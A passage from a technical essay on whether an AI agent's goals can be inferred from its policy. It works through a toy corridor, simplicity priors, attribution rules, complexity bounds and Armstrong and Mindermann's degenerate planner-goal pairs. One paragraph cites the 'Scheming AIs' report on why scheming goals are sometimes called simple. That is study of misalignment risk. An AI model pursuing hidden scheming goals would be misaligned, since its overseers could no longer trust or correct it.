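| 1 for entering cell 5 if the coin is there; otherwise 1 for each entry into cell 3 | Right if the coin is on the right; otherwise in and out of cell 3 for ever | The training inputs only |
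| Zero | Anything | Nowhere exactly, because every policy is optimal in every environment |

An agent's policy can be weak evidence of its goal. For example, an agent with a goal of 0.6 for cell 5 and 0.3 for the coin values the coin, but it walks away every time it sees one on the left.

Amin and Singh's agent makes a new plan for each environment. A trained network with fixed weights can't do this unless its input shows what changed. The corridor agent sees only its cell and the coin's side, so if we built a wall between cells 4 and 5, it would keep pushing against the wall under either goal. If the input did show walls, the best moves under the two goals would differ on some inputs, and if no walls appeared in training, the best moves would match only on the training inputs. Whether two goals share a policy therefore depends on how much the agent can observe. A large language model's input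 can describe almost any situation, so goals that differ in substance will usually lead to different outputs on some input.

### What a prior over functions can separate

A fixed planner p assigns each goal R a policy p(R). We can use a prior P over policies, such as the one that random weights produce, to compare two goals R₁ and R₂ only through the probabilities P(p(R₁)) and P(p(R₂)). If the two policies agree on every possible input, they are the same function, so the probabilities are equal. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that anything we can compute from an object, such as a policy, inherits all of that object's ambiguities. A policy's complexity and probability are both examples.

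In idealised training, policies that fit the data keep their prior odds against each other. Two goals with the same policy fit the same data, so they remain tied however much data comes in. This holds for any prior over functions, whether or not it favours simple ones.

A prior over functions can distinguish two goals only if their policies differ on some input. Even then it may not, because it can assign different policies the same probability.

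Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about a reward is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended use. A tie between goals with identical policies is therefore harmless for anyone who only wants to predict what a network with fixed weights will do. The tie does matter for claims about which goal the agent really has, or about what it would do with a better planner. Breaking the tie requires a separate preference among goals, such as Ng and Russell's penalty, or evidence about the mechanism inside the network.

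In the corridor, the bias can't favour R_right over half of R_right, over the goal that gives the coin some weight, or over the goal with a million random digits. It can favour one way of generalising over another, such as "always move right" over "move towards the coin", since those policies differ when the coin is on the left. If it does, it equally favours every goal that recommends moving right on all six inputs, however simple or complex that goal is.

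## Turning a prior over policies into a prior over goals

Suppose we knew exactly how probable a network makes each policy. To say how probable each goal is, we would also need an *attribution rule*, which assigns a goal to each policy or assigns it no goal at all. The probability of a goal g is then

P(g) = Σ P(π), summed over the policies π to which the rule assigns g.

This is the *induced prior over goals*. Valle Pérez and colleagues get the probability of a function in the same way, by adding up the probability of all the weights that compute it. The induced prior then groups functions into goals. Grouping weights by function depends only on the network's outputs, which anyone can check by running it. But grouping functions by goal also depends on the attribution rule, which people can disagree about even when they agree about every move the agent would make.

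Some rules assign each policy a set of goals, such as all the reward functions for which the policy is optimal. The policy's probability then applies to the set as a whole, and dividing it among those goals requires a further prior over goals.

### Probabilities for the corridor

The corridor has only eight training-consistent policies, so we can work through them by hand. We can measure a policy's simplicity by the size of its decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in moves. The questions can be whether the coin is on the left or whether the agent is in a particular cell. Each question and each final move counts as one node, and a policy whose smallest tree has n nodes gets the weight 2^(−n).

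"Always move right" needs one node, the move itself. "Move towards the coin" needs three, a question about the coin and two moves. Each of the other six policies needs five. For example, the first question in L R R is whether the coin is on the left, and if it is, the second is whether the agent is in cell 2. Training rules out the other 56 policies and leaves the ratios between the weights of these eight unchanged, so we divide each weight by their total, 13/16.

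| Policy | Nodes | Weight | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (R R R) | 1 | 1/2 | 8/13, or 61.5% |
| Towards the coin (L L L) | 3 | 1/8 | 2/13, or 15.4% |
| Each of the other six | 5 | 1/32 | 1/26, or 3.8% |
| The other six together | | 3/16 | 3/13, or 23.1% |

Each of the six odd policies is only a quarter as probable as "move towards the coin", but together they are more probable. *Scheming AIs* (2023) warns against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of a given goal in the set. People sometimes make this mistake when they call the goals of a scheming AI simple because there are so many of them that training is likely to start near one.

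The weights in the table are assumed, but some evidence suggests that real networks rank similar policies in the same order. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one set-up, the cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The network first learned to move the mouse up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then steered the mouse to the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the cheese where possible, and only later steered it directly to the cheese.

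Elliott and colleagues measured complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, which is lower when more of the weights near a network's own do almost as well. The coefficient rose sharply at each change of policy, so the policy that ignored the cheese was the simplest on this measure too. However, the coefficient differs from Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't depend on the policy alone. In the last stage, it drifted down in every run while the policy barely changed.

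Their theory also predicts when a network should switch to a more complex policy. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner that balances regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return, against the coefficient. If two policies differ by δG in regret and δλ in the coefficient, the learner prefers the simpler one until it has seen about n* episodes, where

n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

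In the corridor, the coin is never on the left during training, so both policies have zero regret and the switch never happens. If the coin were on the left in 1% of episodes, "always move right" would have a regret of about 0.009. With an illustrative difference of 10 in the coefficient, the switch would then happen after about 10,000 episodes. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relationship between this idealised learner and stochastic gradient descent is an open problem.

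### Three attributions for one policy

We need to decide which goal the 8/13 for "always move right" should count towards. Under one attribution rule, we assume that the agent cares about outcomes and plans optimally with γ = 0.9. Its goal gives a reward of a for reaching cell 5 and b for landing on the coin, where a and b are at least zero and not both zero. If several such goals fit a policy, we choose one with the fewest non-zero rewards. The goal for "always move right" is then "reach the right end", with probability 8/13, and the goal for "move towards the coin" is "get the coin", with probability 2/13.

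This rule also explains two of the odd policies. If a = 1 and b = 0.9, an agent in cell 2 takes the adjacent coin, worth 0.9, because walking to the right end is worth only 0.81. From cell 3, the coin is worth 0.81 and the right end 0.9, so the agent goes right. This gives the policy L R R, and raising b to 1.1 gives L L R. Each of the other four policies gets stuck from at least one start and collects nothing there, so no goal of this kind makes it optimal. Together, these four have the remaining 2/13 of the probability.

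The probabilities change if we assume a greedy planner that breaks ties by going right. With the goal "get the coin", this planner follows L R R, so the goal's probability drops from 2/13 to 1/26. No goal of this kind then produces the policy "move towards the coin", because this planner always goes right from cell 4.

Another rule uses only the policy's moves. It assigns each policy its policy-matching reward, which is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise, and assumes a greedy planner. The goal "press right" now has probability 8/13. Each policy has its own goal under this rule, so the induced prior over goals is a copy of the prior over policies. A bias toward simple policies becomes a bias toward simple goals, but only because the rule turns each policy into a goal.

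A third possibility is that "always move right" has no goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* optimises some function. They give the two descriptions equal prior odds and use Bayes' rule to work out which better predicts the system's behaviour. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a goal of reaching the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting".

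To apply this to the corridor, we need to know how probable each policy would be if the system were an agent. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, suggest drawing a reward function at random and taking a near-optimal policy for it, which turns a prior over goals into a prior over policies. Suppose we draw a and b independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and take the optimal policy. With the coin on the left, the agent always goes right if b is below 0.81a, and always goes left if a is below 0.81b. Each of these policies has probability 40.5%. L R R and L L R have 9.5% each, and the four policies that get stuck have probability zero. All the agents we could draw go right when the coin is on the right, so they all pass training.

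The table below is based on the probabilities for a device from the decision trees and on the assumption that a system that passes training is equally likely to be a "device" or an "agent".

| Moves in cells 2, 3, 4 with the coin in cell 1 | Probability if a device | Probability if an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R R R | 61.5% | 40.5% | 40% |
| L L L | 15.4% | 40.5% | 72% |
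| L R R | 3.8% | 9.5% | 71% |
| L L R | 3.8% | 9.5% | 71% |
| Each of the other four | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

If we attribute a goal only when "agent" is the more probable description, "always move right" has no goal. The induced prior then assigns 10/13 to "no goal", which covers this policy and the four that get stuck.

The result depends on what we compare agents with. Xu and Rivera measure how goal-directed a policy is by the ratio of its probability under one way of sampling policies to its probability under a less goal-directed way, such as picking one uniformly at random. If we sampled devices uniformly from the eight policies, "always move right" would have a probability of only 12.5% for a device, and the probability that it is an agent would rise to 76%. It looks like a device in the table because the decision trees make that policy very likely for a device.

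Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell apart policies from different sources in random worlds with ten states and four actions. The best clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which policies that pursued a reward tended not to do. They also tried *sparse* reward functions, which give almost no reward in most states, and they mention a simplicity prior over rewards as an alternative. Their method requires choosing a prior over goals first, but the argument from simplicity bias was supposed to produce such a prior.

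### A bound for optimal agents

Although the attributions vary so much, an optimal agent's policy puts limits on the complexity of the simplest goal that would explain it. The following derivation is original, but one half relies on applying a planner to a reward function, and the other on building a policy-matching reward from a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann treat both operations as basic.

Take a finite, fully known environment. Let p* be a planner that takes a reward function with rational values and returns an optimal policy, breaking ties by a fixed rule. A program for p* has to contain a description of the environment, since which policy is optimal depends on the environment. Let R_min be the simplest reward function for which p* returns the policy π.

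The lower limit on K(R_min) comes from applying the earlier inequality K(π) ≤ K(p) + K(R) + c to the planner p* and the goal R_min. Subtracting K(p*) + c from both sides gives K(R_min) ≥ K(π) − K(p*) − c.

For the upper limit, we can turn a program for π into a reward function that gives 0 for doing what π does and −1 for anything else. This is the policy-matching reward minus 1, and the subtraction removes the incentive to shuttle back and forth in the corridor. An agent that follows π always gets 0. Any departure from π gets −1, which the agent can't make up later because no reward is positive, so π is the only optimal policy. The program for this reward is the program for π plus a comparison, so K(R_min) ≤ K(π) + c.

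Together, with c large enough to cover both cases, these give

K(π) − K(p*) − c ≤ K(R_min) ≤ K(π) + c.

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proved a result similar to the lower limit. Of the policies with the highest total reward over t steps, the simplest is at most as complex as the environment with its rewards, plus K(t) and a constant, because a program can simulate the environment, try out the policies and keep one of the best. The result covers only the simplest of the best policies. If all rewards are zero, for example, every policy is among the best, including ones with no short description. The derivation above handles this problem with its fixed rule for ties.

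The upper limit supports a true version of step 3, the claim that a simple policy comes from a simple goal. If an optimal agent's policy is simple, then at least one simple goal makes that policy optimal, though it may not be the agent's actual goal. It also follows that if *every* goal that makes a policy optimal is complex, then the policy must be complex too. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* makes the stronger claim that complex goals only have complex policies, which is false in general.

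Suppose each extra bit of complexity halves a policy's probability. A policy whose simplest goal takes 1,000 bits has a weight of at most 2^(−1000 + c), so a network would be very unlikely to end up with that particular policy. It could still easily end up with *some* policy whose simplest goal is that complex, because there are so many of them.

### The limits of the bound

The two sides of the bound are K(p*) + 2c apart, which can be far more than the difference in complexity between the goals we want to compare. Suppose the planner and its model of the environment take 10,000 bits. An agent with a 50-bit goal could have a policy of about 50 to 10,050 bits, and an agent whose simplest possible goal takes 5,000 bits could have a policy of about 5,000 to 15,000 bits. So the agent with the far more complex goal could have the simpler policy. "Get the coin" and "reach the right end" might differ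 by only a few dozen bits, so we can't use the bound to rank them. In the corridor the bound is uninformative, because six bits and a fixed decoder are enough to describe any policy.

Orseau and colleagues arrive at the same gap from the other direction. With a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, an agent's description as a device is never longer than its description as an agent plus an "interpreter", a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. A comment on an AI safety forum, *We will select for "explicit search processes with simple objectives"*, makes a related point about *mesa-optimizers*, which are trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. According to the comment, the short description is of the whole mesa-optimizer and not just its goal, so a slightly longer goal could be favored if it allowed a shorter planner.

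The bound also concerns only the simplest goal for each policy, so it doesn't break the ties between goals that share a policy.

Real agents aren't exactly optimal either. If we replace p* with a planner p that makes mistakes, the lower limit still holds, but K(p) grows with every bias we have to describe. The upper limit may fail completely, because a planner that sometimes moves at random can't produce a deterministic policy from any reward, and a planner with a fixed habit may do the same thing whatever its goal is. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives some reason to think that size alone doesn't prevent networks from being optimal. It reports finding no environment whose optimal Q-function, the best return available after each move, was too complex for a sufficiently large network to represent. But the evidence is that networks could match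 the best known performance, which may fall short of the optimum.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores computing time. The rules of chess are short, and a program that searches every possible game isn't much longer, so perfect chess is a simple policy in this sense even though nobody could run the program. Hernández-Orallo notes that his limit can fail under a measure that counts time, such as Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. His example is chess, where working out the best move from the rules takes so much computation. The lower limit above can fail in the same way. The upper limit is hardly affected, because checking a move against π takes only one run of π and a comparison.

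This matters for neural networks because an ordinary network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each move. If that isn't enough to compute a good move, its weights have to store some of the answer. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues observe that a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go is very easy to state. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) predicts that this gap will widen, because agents could become much more complex as they grow more capable, while the complexity of human objectives stays constant or grows slowly. If so, the simplicity of agents' policies will become a worse guide to the simplicity of their goals as agents become more capable.

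### A maze that reverses the order

In a maze, the simpler of two policies can correspond to the more complex goal. For example, an agent could be trained in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid of cells, one of which is the exit. The maze has no loops, so exactly one path connects any two cells. The agent sees which cell it is in, which way it is facing and which neighbouring cells are open, and it passes training if it always reaches the exit within 200 moves.

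One policy that passes is to follow the left-hand wall: go left if the way is open, otherwise straight on, otherwise right, and otherwise back. As a decision tree, it has seven nodes, made up of three questions and four moves. The maze has 99 passages between cells, and the wall-follower goes through each at most once in each direction before it has visited every cell, so it needs at most 198 moves.

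Another policy is to take the shortest path to the exit. It can be written as a table with an arrow in each of the 99 cells other than the exit. Exactly one arrow points through each passage, so the table determines the whole maze. By Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem, there are about 5.7 × 10⁴² such mazes on a ten-by-ten grid. Specifying one of them takes about 142 bits, so the table for a typical maze can't have a description much shorter than that.

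The order of simplicity is reversed for goals. "Reach the exit as soon as possible" needs only a reward of 1 for entering the exit and a discount factor, and seven bits are enough to specify which of the 100 cells is the exit. It is hard to find a short, natural goal that makes wall-following optimal. If a goal rewards being in certain cells, the best move from a junction doesn't depend on which way the agent is facing. But at a junction next to a dead end, the wall-follower enters the dead end when it faces one way and moves away from it when it faces the other. Both moves can be optimal only if they are equally good, as they are when all rewards are zero.

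The goal of visiting every cell of this maze and returning to the start depends on the agent's history, and it does fit, since following the wall is one of the quickest ways to achieve it. But that goal stops fitting if we add free-standing walls, because an agent that follows the outer wall can then miss part of the maze, although it will still find an exit on the outer wall. The policy-matching reward, which amounts to "keep your left hand on the wall", still fits. It is short, as the bound requires, but it only restates the policy.

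Orseau and colleagues tested similar behaviour in a small grid world with four coloured balloons. When the system turned each time it faced a wall, they calculated a probability of 1.00 that it was a device. They note that the simple reactive rule seems to remove the need to say the system "wants to avoid walls". However, the only goals they considered were the four balloons. The test therefore shows that the path was a poor way to reach any balloon, but not whether some other goal would have explained it better.

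In the ten-by-ten maze, a preference for simple policies would therefore favour the wall-follower, while a preference for simple goals would favour the agent that takes the shortest path. This is compatible with the bound because the planner has to contain the maze, which puts the 142 bits in K(p*). A seven-bit goal can then produce a policy of 142 bits or more.

If the agent instead trains on many mazes and sees a map of each one, the shortest-path policy no longer has to store any particular maze. A short program that searches the map describes the policy completely, so the policy's Kolmogorov complexity could be lower than that of the table for a single large maze. But the full table of its moves would have very high Lempel-Ziv complexity, so the experiments with random networks give little indication of how likely a network would be to implement such a policy.

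## Why the simplest pairs of planner and goal are degenerate

Most of the attribution rules so far fix a planner first, such as a greedy or an optimal one, and then look for a goal that fits. When nobody knows how an agent plans, another approach is to look for both at once and use Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief, to pick the simplest pair that yields the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that this doesn't work for human beings, who make systematic mistakes in pursuing what they want. They proved several steps of their argument but had only informal arguments for the most important one.

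### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the agent's policy π, which is what the agent would do in every situation. Watching the agent for longer would therefore add no information. The observer only has to find a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the *indifferent planner* p_π, which returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. The policy therefore rules out some planners but no reward functions.

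The corridor agent's behaviour restricted its rewards by six inequalities, but only because the planner was known. If the planner is unknown, an agent that always moves right might want to reach the right end and plan well, want to reach cell 1 but confuse its two moves, or want to spend as long as possible in cell 3 but plan very badly.

A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, gives a more realistic example. Suppose an AI system watches someone drink a lot of coffee and infers that she would prefer to drink less but can't wake up without it. That inference seems sensible, but a system could also notice that people who try heroin then behave as if they want it, and infer that everyone wants heroin and that abstaining is a mistake. Each theory can predict exactly what people do if paired with a suitable account of human error.

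In terms of probability, the observer wants to know how likely the policy π would be if the agent had the goal R. That requires an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over the planners p.

The sum is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

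They also show how badly a machine that tries to help could do because of this ignorance. The machine's regret is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. Whatever policy the machine follows, the person might have a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This result comes from work by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on corrupted reward signals.

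The reason is that every reward function R has a negative, −R. Suppose the largest possible regret is M, and a policy π′ reaches it under R. The best return under −R is at least what π′ gets under −R, so any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to at least M, and one of them must be at least M/2. For example, suppose a helper in cell 3 of the corridor knows only that one end is worth 1 and the other −1. If it walks to the wrong end, it gets −0.9 instead of 0.9, a regret of 1.8. If it shuttles in the middle forever, it gets 0 and has a regret of 0.9 either way, which is the lowest regret it can guarantee.

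### Three pairs that fit any policy

Results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, usually matter little in practice because a preference for simplicity gets round them. Without assumptions, a thousand past sunrises don't make another one any more likely, but a simplicity prior favours the rule "the sun rises every day" over rules with an exception tomorrow. Likewise, a simplicity prior over pairs of planner and goal would give each pair a probability that falls as its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R), rises, so we might expect it to favour sensible pairs over contrived ones.

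Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy π and that nobody would accept as an account of what the agent wants.

The pair (p_π, 0) consists of the indifferent planner and a reward function that is zero everywhere, so it describes an agent that follows π without preferring any outcome to another.

The pair (p_g, R_π) consists of the greedy planner and the policy-matching reward. It describes an agent whose only goal is to take the actions it does take, so it always achieves its goal.

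The pair (−p_g, −R_π) flips the sign of both parts. For any planner p, the planner −p reverses the sign of the reward function before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g always picks the move with the lowest immediate reward, so under this pair the agent always does what it least wants to do.

These are *degenerate decompositions*, pairs that yield the policy but put all the information into one part. The table gives the three pairs for "always move right" in the corridor, followed by a natural-looking pair and its negative. The last column shows what an optimal planner with γ = 0.9 would do if given the goal from each pair.

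| Planner | Goal | What an optimal planner would do with this goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right whatever its goal | Zero | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for each move right, 0 for each move left | End up shuttling between cells 3 and 4 for ever |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move right, 0 for each move left | Walk left into cell 1 |
| Optimal | 1 for entering cell 5 | Walk right into cell 5 |
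| Optimal for the negative of its goal | −1 for entering cell 5 | Never enter cell 5 |

All five pairs predict the same moves on all six inputs, but a machine built to help the agent achieve its goal would act differently under each pair.

### The proof that they are nearly as simple as possible

These three pairs have short descriptions because adding a few lines to a program for the policy is enough to build any of them. No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, since running the planner on the reward function yields the policy.

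To make this exact, Armstrong and Mindermann define six basic operations.

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| f₁ | Adds the zero reward to a planner, giving (p, 0) |
| f₂ | Adds the greedy planner to a reward function, giving (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | Runs a planner on its reward function, giving the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | Flips both signs, turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | Turns a policy π into the indifferent planner p_π |
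| f₆ | Turns a policy π into the policy-matching reward R_π |

Each one is a short program in any ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that tries each move and stores the best so far.

Three chains of these operations turn any pair that fits π into a degenerate one. F₁ runs the planner on the reward function to get π, turns π into the indifferent planner p_π, and adds the zero reward, which gives (p_π, 0). F₂ gets π in the same way, turns it into its policy-matching reward R_π, and adds the greedy planner p_g, which gives (p_g, R_π). F₃ applies F₂ and then flips both signs, which gives (−p_g, −R_π). We also define F₄ as the sign flip alone.

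The cost of the chains depends on the programming language L. The *F-complexity* of L is the largest number of bits that any of the four chains can add to any pair:

max [K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)], over all pairs (p, R) and all four chains F_i.

L is *c-reasonable* if its F-complexity is at most c.

To prove Proposition 7, let (p, R) be the simplest pair that fits π. The chain F₁ turns it into (p_π, 0), so K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are within c bits of the simplest pair.

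Proposition 8 compares any pair (p, R) that fits the policy with its sign-flipped version, (−p, −R). Flipping both signs adds at most c bits, and flipping them again restores the original pair, so the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits. The most sensible account of a person's goals therefore has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which she wants the exact opposite.

Both propositions depend on c being small, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't give it a value. They call a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively low enough. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft complained that the corresponding constant could be large, and that the number of pairs about as simple as the degenerate ones grows exponentially with it.

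The complaint seems fair, because a pair can be close to the minimum in bits and still be far less probable than the simplest pair. Suppose that the simplest pair takes a million bits and that the chains need a few lines of code, or 500 bits. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, the simplest pair is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as one that is 500 bits longer. So if the sensible pair were the simplest, a simplicity prior could pick it out from the three degenerate pairs with near certainty.

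The sign flip is harder to deal with in this way. Flipping a sign takes very little code, perhaps none. A planner that maximises return is as long as one that minimises it, and the goal can assign −1 to entering cell 5 as easily as 1. Economists usually write about maximising utility and engineers about minimising cost, and neither convention is obviously simpler. If a simplicity prior did favour the right sign, it would be by a few bits that depend on arbitrary choices in the design of the language.

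### Other measures of simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other kinds of simplicity, and the degenerate pairs, or close variants of them, are still among the simplest under each one.

If we look for the simplest goal and assume nothing about the planner, we always get the zero reward, which fits every policy by Theorem 1. Arguments that appeal to the simplicity of an AI system's goal are therefore only meaningful if they also assume something about how the system plans. Looking for a simple planner instead gives the greedy planner or its negative, and the goal then just restates the policy.

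One could also require the planner and the goal to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. In the corridor, for example, one such planner moves right whatever its goal when the coin is on the left, and is greedy when the coin is on the right. Its goal assigns 1 to moving right when the coin is on the right, and 0 to everything else. This pair also yields "always move right". Both parts have some content, but we learn no more from the pair about what the agent wants than we did from the original pairs. By choosing which situations the planner handles in each way, we can divide the complexity between planner and goal in almost any proportion.

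Other measures count computing time as well as length. The indifferent planner does well on these too, because it runs exactly as fast as the policy. The greedy planner with a policy-matching reward is normally slower, because it runs the policy once for every available move to find the one that earns 1. With two moves, as in the corridor, this doubles the running time, which adds one bit under Levin's Kt. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid the extra time. If the planner can read the reward function's program, it can detect that the program consists of a policy and a comparison, and run the policy just once.

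The same thing happens if we exclude the degenerate pairs by name. There are only three, so this takes about two bits of information, but the simplest remaining pairs then include near-copies, such as the indifferent planner with a reward of 1 for entering cell 3. Excluding those takes more information and leaves further variants among the simplest pairs. Someone who continued until only sensible pairs were left would have specified by hand most of what the simplicity prior was supposed to provide.

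### Whether the sensible pair is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair we want is not simpler than all the degenerate ones. If it were, the degenerate pairs wouldn't matter. They call a pair *reasonable* if it agrees with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. Their Conjecture 9 is that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum. They don't define reasonable pairs more exactly, because an exact definition would nearly solve the problem of finding one. They describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

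A reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about human biases. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. This is an example of *anchoring*, in which people's judgements shift towards an irrelevant number. A planner that reproduces it has to contain the size of the effect for each person and each product, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner also has to reproduce hundreds of other biases.

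One could calculate a person's regret in every situation from a reasonable pair, so the pair contains a detailed record of when and how badly people go wrong. The degenerate pairs contain no such record, because the regret is always zero with (p_π, 0) and (p_g, R_π), and with (−p_g, −R_π) the agent loses 1 at every step, whatever it does.

However, the policy is already very complex, because it includes how much each person would pay for chocolate after seeing each number. For the conjecture to hold, classifying some of this behaviour as a mistake must take a lot of *extra* information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people classify the same behaviour differently. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in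 which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. So a particular reasonable pair would contain information about whoever made the judgements, as well as about the person being judged.

The other argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. The economic theory of revealed preference comes closest, but it assumes that people are rational, so it treats failing to get something as evidence of not wanting it.

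The reasoning behind the conjecture can be put as an inequality. Let B be the function that gives the agent's regret in each state. A reasonable pair determines both π and B, given the environment, so it can't be much simpler than the two together. The degenerate pairs are about as simple as π alone. The conjecture therefore holds if

K(π, B) is greater than K(π) by much more than c.

Armstrong and Mindermann's draft included an assumption of this form, with a gap of five times a constant. The reviewer who had worried about the constant called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's response. In the published paper, the claim is a conjecture.

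### The shortest program might contain the goal

All three arguments for the conjecture have a gap. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour has two parts, one describing what she wants and one describing how she imperfectly tries to get it. We could then split the program between the two parts, run an optimal planner on the first, and compare the results with what she does. K(π, B) would therefore be only slightly greater than K(π), and the conjecture would be false.

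Armstrong and Mindermann's results are all consistent with this possibility. The degenerate pairs would still be within c bits of the minimum, but above it, because the shortest way to write any of them would be to write the sensible pair first and then add a few lines. For example, "Want nothing, and do whatever a person with these wants and these flaws would do" is longer than a plain description of the wants and the flaws.

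The arguments for the conjecture don't rule out that a sensible pair could be the shortest way to generate a policy, even if both are enormously complex. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every program that generates the policy. For example, "twenty nines in a row" and "10²⁰ − 1" describe the same number, and each contains information that the bare digits don't. That doesn't make the shortest description of the number longer than the number's complexity, which is by definition the length of that description. People have never had a complete record of anyone's policy, let alone the shortest program for it, so their failure to find a simple rule is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

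The sensible pair seems to be the shortest program for some agents but not others. It is clearly not the shortest for an agent that always moves right in the corridor. The optimal planner with the goal "reach cell 5" needs a map of the corridor and a routine to search it, while the degenerate pairs need little more than the word "right". The sensible pair may be the shortest for the agent that sees a map of each maze and takes the shortest path, since the shortest program for that policy is probably a search routine and a statement of the goal. A simplicity prior would then favour the sensible pair over (p_π, 0), though it could still fail to determine the sign of the goal.

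Humans could resemble either agent. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives some reasons to doubt that the human policy divides neatly into a planner and a goal. The brain often uses the same machinery for different purposes. Moral judgements about purity, for instance, draw partly on disgust. Armstrong also argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, while biases such as hindsight bias and the illusion of control resemble neither anchoring nor each other. If so, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might be a simulation of her brain, with no division between wants and mistakes. In that case, a sensible pair would need extra bits to impose one. This makes the conjecture plausible for humans but doesn't prove it.

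Even the most obvious evidence of what people want, their own statements, does not by itself rule out degenerate pairs, because saying something is also an action. If someone watching television says that she ought to be exercising, her remark seems to contradict the theory that she always does exactly what she wants. But a degenerate pair can treat the remark as one more action that she wanted to perform, as we might treat a dishonest politician's promises. Armstrong points out that the same applies to psychology papers, and even to the combined behaviour of all human beings. To use any of it as testimony, the observer has to assume that people at least sometimes report their preferences.

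### A parallel with physics

If the argument were sound, it might also show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws, L, with initial conditions, C, so that L applied to C gives the whole history of the world, E, just as a planner applied to a goal gives a policy. Here too there are degenerate pairs, such as empty initial conditions with a law that "E happens", or initial conditions that are E itself with a law that does nothing. Both are at most slightly more complex than the true pair, since they can use the true pair to generate E. The true laws are also complicated and contain information that the history lacks, and physicists haven't fully described them despite centuries of effort. Yet few people would conclude that simplicity can't help to find them.

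*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that the choice between two theories that make the same predictions matters much less in physics. It describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but we could use either to predict an eclipse. The choice matters more for preferences, because two accounts of what people want can fit everything people do and still have vastly different consequences if a machine acts on them.

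This reply is right about prediction, but physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. They answer by changing the initial conditions and keeping the laws the same. If the only law is "E happens", the answer is always E, so even posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. The choice of laws and initial conditions therefore matters in physics, and physicists apparently manage to choose a good pair.

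A better reply is that the history of the world shows the same laws acting on many different inputs. A dropped stone, an orbiting moon and a tide all obey one law of gravity, and experimenters can set up new cases. If we require a law to take each moment to the next, we can therefore check it against a huge number of examples. "E happens" isn't a law of this kind. A planner is a function from goals to policies, but we only ever see one policy from each agent. To test a claim about someone's planner in the same way, we would have to give her a different goal, keep her habits and errors the same, and watch what she did. Even the whole policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows, doesn't include what the agent would do with another goal.

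The parallel therefore exposes a weakness in Conjecture 9 but doesn't refute the argument. The three reasons for the conjecture apply almost equally well to physics, where the corresponding conclusion is hard to believe. Theorem 1 is beyond dispute, and the near-tie between a goal and its opposite also seems to hold in any ordinary language. Proposition 7 is true but weaker than it sounds, since a simplicity prior can separate pairs only a few bits apart. The claim that the simplest pair is the wrong one rests on Conjecture 9, and for humans it remains plausible but unproved.

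### From people to networks

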